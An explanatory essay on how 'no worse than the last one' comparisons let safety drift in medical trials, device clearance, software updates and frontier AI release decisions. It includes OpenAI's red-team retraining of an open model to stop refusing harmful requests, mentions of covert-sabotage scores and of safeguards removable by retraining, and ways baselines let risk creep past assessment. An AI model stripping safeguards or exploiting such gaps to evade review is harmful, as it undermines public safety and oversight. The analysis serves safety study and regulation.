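Most people ask more of self-driving cars than a 10 per cent improvement. In 2019 the psychologist Peng Liu and colleagues published a survey of 499 people in China about the levels of traffic risk they would accept from human-driven and self-driving vehicles. Respondents found the two equally tolerable only when self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe. About half would broadly accept a risk only if it were roughly 100 times lower than the existing one. For injury crashes, Waymo's cars would meet the four-to-five-times standard but fall far short of the 100-times standard.

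Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, also found that people require more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver. In three studies with 4,566 participants, they traced this demand to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs better than a person. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which people overestimate how safely they drive. The safer they think they are, the safer they want the car to be. Shariff and colleagues warn that these biases, which proved hard to overcome, could substantially delay a technology that saves lives.

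A version of the reversal test supports the charge of bias. In a country where all cars drive themselves and 36,000 people die on the roads each year, hardly anyone would vote to bring back human drivers if that meant 4,000 more deaths a year. Someone who would reject that change, but would also reject adopting self-driving cars to reduce deaths from 40,000 to 36,000, seems to be defending whatever is already in place.

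But some of the demand is reasonable, because drunk and reckless drivers raise the average crash rate. The careful driver in the earlier example has two injury crashes per million miles against an average of 3.8, so a car would have to be 47 per cent safer than average just to match that driver. Shariff and colleagues are right that people overrate themselves, but even if they stopped, many would still have a sound reason to reject a car that is 10 per cent safer than average.

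People may also doubt the figure. If a company estimates from limited data that its car is 10 per cent safer, the car could easily be no safer or even less safe, and a customer who asks for a large measured improvement is protecting against that error. Others object to risks they can't control, to danger shifted onto pedestrians, or to a single fault that could affect every car in a city. Psychologists who study risk perception have long found that such concerns don't come only from ignorance of the statistics.

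Asking what would change a person's mind is one way to separate reasons from bias. People who accept a smaller safety improvement as the evidence gets better were at least partly concerned about uncertainty, while those who accept one after pedestrians and cyclists are shown to be safer were concerned about fairness. If somebody still wants a hundredfold improvement after years of good data for every group of road users, that demand is hard to justify, because other people die while it goes unmet.

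Regulators can't ignore a demand even when it is unjustified. RAND reports Kalra's warning that a backlash after one crash by a relatively safe self-driving car could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than a later start. Kalra therefore thought the right time to release the cars was probably "somewhere in between" when they first become safer than the average driver and when they are nearly perfect.

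## How a series of "no worse than the last one" approvals can lower safety

Developers keep changing an AI product after its first approval. Comparing each new version with the previous one takes less work than repeating the original assessment, but if the rule allows each version to be slightly less safe than the last, the small losses can add up.

Suppose a diagnostic program seriously harms 2.0 of every 1,000 patients, and a regulator accepts any successor whose rate of harm is at most 10 per cent higher than that of the product before it. If every successor uses the whole margin, the rate after n approvals is

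2.0 × 1.1ⁿ per 1,000

The rate is 2.2 harms per 1,000 after one approval, 2.9 after four and 4.3 after eight. Each new product passed, but the eighth is more than twice as dangerous as the original product, and the regulator would have rejected it in a direct comparison with the original. With the 20 per cent margin used in the Swedish breast-screening trial, the rate could double in four approvals. If the margin is instead a fixed 0.2 extra harms per 1,000, the rate rises more slowly, reaching 3.6 after eight approvals.

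These are worst cases, because a company usually has to show with statistical confidence that its product is within the margin. A product exactly on the margin passes such a test only about 2.5 per cent of the time, but one with a smaller decline passes more easily. If each product is 5 per cent worse than the last, eight approvals bring the rate to 3.0. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

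### Drift with no margin

A margin of zero would prevent any decline if regulators could measure harm perfectly, but test results vary by chance. Suppose the regulator knows that the current product harms 2.0 patients per 1,000, and accepts a new version if it harms no more than 20 patients in a trial of 10,000. A version with a true rate of 2.2 per 1,000 has a 39 per cent chance of passing. If the company tests five such versions in separate trials, the chance that at least one passes is 91 per cent. A regulator who sees only the successful trial cannot know about the other four.

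Careless trials make this loss of safety worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. That inferior treatment may then become the baseline for the next trial.

Comparing each product with the last one can also raise safety. If every successor is 10 per cent safer than the one before, the rate falls from 2.0 to 0.9 after eight approvals, and each improvement raises the standard for the next product. Whether safety rises or falls depends on what companies submit and on how well the tests distinguish better versions from worse ones.

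### Simulated drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 drug trials to find out how often bio-creep would happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with an approved one, and the new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. If three new drugs in a row each kept only half of the previous drug's effect, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.05. They counted a drug as ineffective if its ratio was 1.10 or less, and as harmful if its ratio was below 1.

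They ran each series 1,000 times under nine assumptions about how good new drugs tend to be. The table gives the highest rates under any of the nine, for trials that stopped after 100 bad outcomes.

| Setting | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Effects vary at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
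| Effects fall steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Effects fall, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the old drug | 48% | 36% |

Bio-creep was rare when drugs kept their effect from one trial to the next. Most of the new drugs were reasonably good, and many of the others failed their trials. Larger trials reduced the highest rate of ineffective approvals to 1.0 per cent.

Problems arose when the drugs' effects changed over time. A trial of drug B against drug A shows only how they compare at the time of the trial. If A has become less effective since it was tested against a placebo, B can match it and still be nearly useless. Everson-Stewart and Emerson modelled this by reducing the share of patients who responded to any of the drugs from 95 to 45 per cent over the series. Even with the largest trials, an ineffective drug was then approved in up to 10.2 per cent of series. These series also tended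 to start with an overestimate of the first drug's effect, which made every later comparison too easy to pass.

In one of their settings with falling effects, no series approved an ineffective drug when the quality of new drugs was independent of the current standard. When new drugs were on average slightly worse than the current standard, as copies of it might be, 23 per cent of series approved an ineffective drug, even with the correct analysis. The second case is closer to software, because each version usually descends from the one before.

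*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, found that margins do not protect against a decline in treatment effects on average. This result is less reassuring than those of the constant-effect simulations.

### Policies for approving software updates

A company can update software far more often than it can develop a new drug. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested six automatic policies for deciding which updates to accept, using simulated programs that classified patients as ill or healthy. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detected) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) fell by more than 0.05, and at least one of them rose.

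This rule allows performance to decline gradually through trade-offs. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 0.80. The first update lowers sensitivity to 0.775 and raises specificity to 0.8125. The second raises sensitivity to 0.7875 and lowers specificity to 0.7875. Both updates are acceptable under the rule, but the program is now worse on both measures than at the start.

The "fixed" policy keeps the first version forever, and the "blind" policy accepts every update. "Baseline" compares each update with the first version, while "reset" compares it with the last approved version. The other two, BAC and BABR, compare each update with the latest approved version and with earlier ones. They also limit the errors that accumulate over many tests.

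In one simulation, the developer kept proposing updates like the two above. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. An approval is bad if the new version would be unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals in a 15-round window, and the sensitivity of the final version.

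| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Not reported | No better than guessing | 15.0 | 0.711 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.3 | 0.749 |
| Reset | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 |
| BAC | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 |

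Comparing with the last version gave the worst result of the five reported policies when updates were getting worse, and the best when many updates were improvements. Comparing with the first version (the "baseline" policy) prevented a long decline, but once the program was well above its starting point, this policy allowed it to fall most of the way back.

BAC did well in both simulations. It accepts an update only if the update is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so a series of small losses cannot add up unnoticed. Its error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. BABR also gives the developer more budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

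This control delays improvements. When the developer proposed large improvements every round, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the whole period under BAC, 0.771 under "reset" and 0.790 under "blind". That is a modest loss in exchange for protection against a decline that the developer may not intend. Feng and colleagues note that a company might submit a worse version because it wants a simpler or cheaper program, or because it has fitted the program too closely to its training data.

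Each simulation had only 50 runs, so a rate of 0.02 can come from a single run. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes a stable patient population. When the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC's final version had a sensitivity of 0.633, while the original would have had 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval policies that still control errors as conditions change.

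### Medical devices and their ancestors

Since 1976, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear a medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Under this procedure, known as 510(k), the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. The chain can go back to devices sold before the law existed, many of which nobody had assessed.

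*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traces one such chain. In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. Its ancestry included 95 devices. A finding of equivalence to an earlier device, called a predicate, meant only that the ASR was "no less safe and no less effective than a predicate", the paper explains. Even a device its maker had voluntarily recalled could serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded.

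Surgeons began using metal-on-metal hip implants in the 1930s, but *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* reports that a metal-and-plastic design largely replaced the early ones because fewer patients needed another operation soon afterwards. Despite this record, DePuy introduced the ASR, another metal-on-metal hip, in 2004. It recalled the implant in 2010 after registries in Australia and in England and Wales reported unexpectedly high rates of early repeat surgery, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*.

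Nobody measured a small loss of safety at each of the 95 links in the hip case, though it is often presented as an example of gradual decline. The case shows two other weaknesses of a chain. The first devices had never passed a test of their own, so equivalence to them established little. Manufacturers could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, and a new combination of old parts can fail in ways the earlier devices did not. Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reported that researchers wanted the FDA to require full premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA began requiring this for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

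Nearly all medical AI in the United States reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. A study reported by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, found that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024 had been cleared this way.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined the chains of predecessors behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. For more than a third of the devices, the immediate predecessor contained no AI. In haematology and radiology, the last predecessor with an AI component could date from as far back as 2001. In radiology, the task also changed often from one device to the next. A program that measures a tumour and one that decides which scans a doctor should read first make different kinds of error, so no single rate of harm can show that one is "no worse" than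 the other. The study found few recalls that might have involved the AI components, which is mildly encouraging, but recalls only cover failures that somebody has noticed and traced to the software.

### Changes approved in advance

For a long time the FDA cleared only "locked" programs, which could not change without another review. In 2019, it proposed letting companies specify changes in advance, along with how they would check them. Congress gave this idea a legal basis in 2022 and called it a "predetermined change control plan."

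A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may still need one.

The protocol determines whether a plan permits drift. Suppose a stroke detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent. A protocol that requires each update to detect at least 88 per cent of strokes sets a fixed limit, but one that allows each update to be two percentage points worse than the version in use would let sensitivity fall to 80 per cent after five updates. The FDA can prevent this when it reviews the plan, because it sees the rule for the whole series before the first update.

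The 2022 law also stops drift under a device's change plan from spreading to other products. A company that uses a device with such a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not a version changed later under the plan. Each newly cleared device can still serve as the predicate for the next one.

### AI models and their predecessors

Developers of frontier AI models also compare each model with their own previous ones, as Anthropic did when it judged Mythos 5.1's gain in covert ability too small to change its risk rating. One such finding is reasonable, but a long series would be less so because small increases add up. If a developer regards a rise of three percentage points on a test of covert sabotage as too small to matter, six releases could raise the score by 18 points without triggering a new assessment. Anthropic has so far produced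 full risk reports between such comparisons.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison part of a formal procedure. Developers of the most advanced models can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code reduces some of their duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

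The reference model must meet three conditions for the risk in question. It must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have passed the code's full risk assessment, with a report submitted to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, a condition that is met automatically if the developer built the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

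The new model must also meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. When judging the benchmarks and known differences, the developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information.

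If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not have to get independent external evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to it afterwards to study that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates that the code otherwise requires at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer still has to assess the model and find its risks acceptable.

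This is a stricter test than substantial equivalence, because the developer has to judge the reference model's risks rather than just point to its legal status. But the two systems have a similar gap. Like American devices from before 1976, AI models from before July 2025 can serve as a baseline without having gone through the new assessment. A similarly safe model can also become the next reference model once the developer has assessed and reported it. The code doesn't limit how many times this can happen or how much the minor gains can add up to.

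The benchmark condition allows scores to rise very little, so a large gradual increase in dangerous abilities is unlikely to go unnoticed. Drift is more likely in what light benchmarks measure badly, such as a model's tendency to deceive or the strength of its safeguards. The exemptions remove the outside tests and regular updates most likely to reveal this drift. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to meet the full requirements for every model that relied on it.

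### When each new policy becomes the next baseline

In reinforcement learning, the size of the possible drift follows directly from the guarantee. A safe policy improvement method ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's. Let π₀ be the original policy and πₖ the policy after k rounds, each of which uses the previous policy as its baseline. If the guarantee holds in every round, the losses add up to at most kζ, and the chance that it fails at least once is at most kδ. So

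Pr[ρ(πₖ) ≥ ρ(π₀) − kζ] ≥ 1 − kδ

If the original return is 0.4, with ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, then after one round the return is at least 0.38 with 95 per cent confidence. After eight rounds, it is only guaranteed to be at least 0.24, with 60 per cent confidence. The true return may well have risen, since these methods usually improve on their baseline, but the guarantee does not show that it has.

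The hospital can bring the total confidence back to 95 per cent by setting δ to 0.05/8 in each round. This requires only a few more records, because δ appears inside a logarithm in the SPIBB formula. Keeping the total loss within ζ requires about 64 times as many records per round, because each round may then lose only ζ/8 and the error term shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

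Each new policy also changes which records the hospital collects. In the earlier example, SPIBB stopped recommending drug A because drug B looked better. If B's advantage was luck, the hospital needs to compare the two again, but the new policy produces no records of A. A program that uses only the latest records has to copy the new baseline wherever data are scarce, so it never gives A either. If the hospital keeps the old records and adds the new ones, further experience with B can correct the mistake.

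### Remedies and their costs

The table uses the earlier example of the diagnostic program that harms 2.0 patients per 1,000. It shows the highest harm rate each rule permits at any point over eight approvals, assuming regulators can measure the rates exactly.

| Rule | Highest permitted rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At most 10% worse than the last product | 4.3 |
| At most 10% worse than the first product | 2.2 |
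| At most 10% worse in total, shared among the eight approvals | 2.2 |
| At most 10% worse than the last product, with a full review after every third approval that withdraws anything worse than the first product | 2.7 |
| At most 10% worse than the last product, and never above 2.5 | 2.5 |

A frozen baseline is the simplest remedy, but it allows later products to lose everything their predecessors gained, as the "baseline" policy did in the simulation by Feng and colleagues. Testing against it can also become difficult, because doctors cannot ethically give patients an outdated treatment just to preserve a comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, therefore recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo trials, although those results may no longer apply to today's patients. With software, a developer can run the old version on today's cases. Comparing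 each update with both the first version and the best later one would prevent decline and protect gains with little extra effort.

A cumulative margin lets a company divide a fixed allowance among its updates. Sharing 10 per cent equally among eight approvals leaves about 1.2 per cent for each, and such small differences are hard to detect. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed about 106,000 women for a margin of 20 per cent. If eight successive programs had to share that margin, each trial would need about 6.8 million women for the same chance of success. A company could avoid most of this extra testing by making fewer, larger updates. If the options are known in advance, researchers can also test them all together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for treatments of different lengths, so none of them becomes the baseline for the next trial.

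Periodic full reviews catch problems that a comparison with the previous version misses, such as a new use of the product or a change in its patients. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. Such reviews take time and skilled people, and harm can increase between them. They also have to be able to end in withdrawal, because a review that always took the current product as its baseline would be another approval in the same series.

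An absolute ceiling stops the decline at a known level, whatever happened earlier in the series. The regulator has to choose that level and measure the product's actual rate of harm, steps that a comparison can sometimes avoid. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a program with a rate of 2.0 is below a ceiling of 2.5 takes about 31,000 cases. For a program with a rate of 2.42, it takes about 1.5 million, so in practice companies would have to stay well under the ceiling. Safety could still decline while the rate remains under the ceiling, so the comparison is still useful. For most software, the best approach combines a ceiling with a comparison against the best earlier version. For catastrophic risks from frontier models, nobody can measure the rate that the ceiling limits, so regulators have to rely more on a periodic review of the whole safety argument.

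## Added risk as a test for releasing AI models

Nobody can measure how often a frontier model would lead to a catastrophe, so before releasing one, developers usually ask the narrower question of whether it would make a catastrophe more likely than it already is with existing tools. Any such increase is the model's marginal risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, limits should usually apply to the increase in risk.

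### Six steps for open models

Researchers worked out the test in detail during a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Once people have copies of such a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see what they do with it. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. In 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of these models, but researchers disagreed about how dangerous they were. Some had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the internet.

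Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the two sides were often analysing different parts of the problem. They proposed six steps, based on the way computer security experts analyse threats:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
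3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

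Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps themselves to two kinds of misuse. The first was using a model to search software for weaknesses. Hackers had used automated tools to do this for years, and defenders could use the same tools to fix weaknesses first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and judged the added risk low. The second was making fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made this possible, but open models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and many of them ran on a phone or laptop. People had already suffered harm, and effective defences seemed hard to find, so the added risk was considerable.

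The conclusion about software weaknesses dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Anyone relying on it now would need to repeat the analysis with current models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The analyst can compare open models with older technology, closed models or something else, and that choice can decide the result.

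### Six percentage points or one

Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time if the attackers have no AI, 7 per cent with the best existing models, and 8 per cent with a new one. The new model adds six percentage points against a pre-AI baseline, but one against a post-AI baseline. A company that allows an increase of up to three points would reject the model using the first baseline and release it using the second.

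Both figures are correct. The one-point figure is the difference this release would make today, so it is the right one for deciding whether withholding the model would prevent attacks. The six-point figure compares an attacker who has this model with an attacker who has no AI. Most of that difference existed before the new model, but someone who looks only at the one-point figure won't notice that attacks have become four times as likely to succeed as they would be with no AI.

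*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that, with a post-AI baseline, each model can seem safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this accumulation, which also affects series of medical devices, may go undetected across the whole industry.

A baseline fixed at the technology of 2023 also counts as pre-AI, but it includes a capable chatbot, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. If the models of 2023 had raised the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the new model would add five percentage points instead of six.

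*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether a company using a post-AI baseline should count its own existing systems or only its competitors'. If the same company had released the model that raised the success rate to 7 per cent, it could use that release to justify the next one.

### The baselines in company policies

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. The table gives the wording of several policies. The entries for Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and describe the policies in force in June 2025.

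| Policy | What the developer compares a model with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fixed 2023 baseline, for risk before safeguards | Pre-AI (fixed at 2023) |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Amazon, 2025 | "Other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Post-AI |
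| Meta, 2026 | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI | Pre-AI |

Amazon's wording could cover other companies' models, as Williams and colleagues point out, but it doesn't mention them. The new model in the example adds one point if those models count as existing tools and six if they don't.

Meta's 2025 policy based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached the "critical" level only if the scenario would not happen without that model, and Meta did not make clear how it would test this. Read literally, the condition is very hard to meet. A model that raised the chance of a successful attack from 7 to 30 per cent would not count as "critical", because the attack was already possible without it.

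The 2026 successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed the comparison. It covers only outcomes that are "net new", which now means that nobody could bring them about "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI". Several of its cybersecurity scenarios likewise describe attacks that take much less money or time than they would without frontier AI. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios. The "uniquely enable" test remains, but only as one of two ways for a model to reach "critical".

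This change makes Meta's standard stricter, because a new model that is no better than a competitor's can now count as high risk. Meta then has to add safeguards that reduce the risk before releasing the model. The company still tests comparable models and publishes the results, but only as context for its decision.

Meta begins with a fixed test score. If a model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk of enabling major cyberattacks as "moderate or lower". Only models that do better go on to more realistic tests. The score is easier to check than a claim about what attackers could do without AI, but judging 75 per cent to be low enough still depends on such a claim.

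### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, withhold it from others, and see how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

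The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, and blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The pre-AI baseline here is the internet of 2025 without AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

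| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The group with AI did slightly worse, but a difference of one person means very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This makes a fourfold increase like the one in the example unlikely for these novices and models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

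Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

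The trial also shows that experts can easily misjudge the baseline. Without AI, far fewer people completed the core tasks than forecast, but many more grew cells than expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in writing.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners, the laboratory was already equipped, and the models date from mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members developed the models, was one of the trial's funders. The funders commented on parts of the design but did not control it.

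A trial against a post-AI baseline would need a different control group, with access to all the existing models but not the new one. The trial would also have to be much larger. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2 to 8 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 200 people in each group. To detect a rise from 7 to 8 per cent, they need about 11,000 in each. Nobody is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial with 22,000 novices before each release, so developers who use a post-AI baseline mostly compare the models' test scores instead.

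### OpenAI's comparison with released models

OpenAI made such a comparison in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights. Testing the model only as released would have been misleading, because an attacker could retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

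OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. It then trained one version on biology problems while the model searched the web, and another on 264 hacking challenges. It compared these versions with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its closed model o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests.

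In biology, the retrained model was generally the most capable of the open models, and its lead was statistically significant on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. Neither model could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

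Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. Its safety advisers concluded that the retrained versions did not reach that level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

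The comparison with open models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model. The others may have been more capable than their scores suggested, so the true gap was probably smaller than measured.

The comparison with o3 could instead understate the new model's added risk. The public could use o3 only with its safeguards on, but Wallace and colleagues used a version without refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker might get by tricking the public one. If real attackers could get much less, the comparison made existing tools look more dangerous than they were. Still, o3 was a stricter baseline than ChatGPT Agent, a newer product that OpenAI was already treating as "High" in biology. Almost any open model of the time would have looked harmless beside ChatGPT Agent.

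Wallace and colleagues also mention things that affect added risk but that test scores leave out, such as how easy a model is to run and retrain and how often it makes things up. They warn that developers of open models must consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of small advances could eventually reach a high or critical level of risk. OpenAI's first question is partly about absolute risk, although the "High" level in biology is itself a comparison. It requires a model to give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", meaning help they would not otherwise have.

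A comparison on the day of release also does not show how much harm an open model could do later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users can keep retraining the model, and recommends deciding beforehand which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

### How quickly a post-AI baseline moves

The baseline changed while OpenAI was studying it. SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished its analysis. OpenAI's new model then became part of the baseline for everyone else.

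Open models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from test scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

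Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. It doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months by Mozilla's estimate, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

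With gaps this short, a model can pass a post-AI test because its developer waited. Suppose a company finishes a model in June. Attacks using the model succeed 8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for attacks using the best existing tools. The model adds five percentage points, which is over a three-point limit, so the company holds it back. In December someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The company's model now adds nothing and passes, although it is as dangerous as it was in June.

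The developer of the open model may have used the same reasoning. If it counted closed models as existing tools, it could have argued that its own model added little to what people could already get from them. So a closed model with good filters can help justify an open model with none, which then becomes the baseline for the next closed model. Such a baseline rarely falls, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. It can fall if defences improve, for example when software companies fix the weaknesses that existing models can find.

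These estimates of the gap come from tests of general ability and hacking. They don't show how soon an open model will match a closed one at helping with a biological weapon. The difference between Raschka's figure and Barry's suggests that developers need to measure each danger separately.

### Handicaps and risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice of baseline as unresolved. A static baseline is consistent and gives developers a clear benchmark. But a company that keeps to one could fall behind if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and the forum doubts that companies could keep to it without industry-wide standards. A static baseline also doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the success rate without AI from 2 to 4 per cent, a developer still using a 2023 baseline would wrongly attribute those two percentage points to its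 model.

A moving baseline accounts for such changes, but the forum warns that it permits "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up though none is large enough to stop a release. One irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by publishing a dangerous model. For that reason, some developers' policies let them relax their own safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones.

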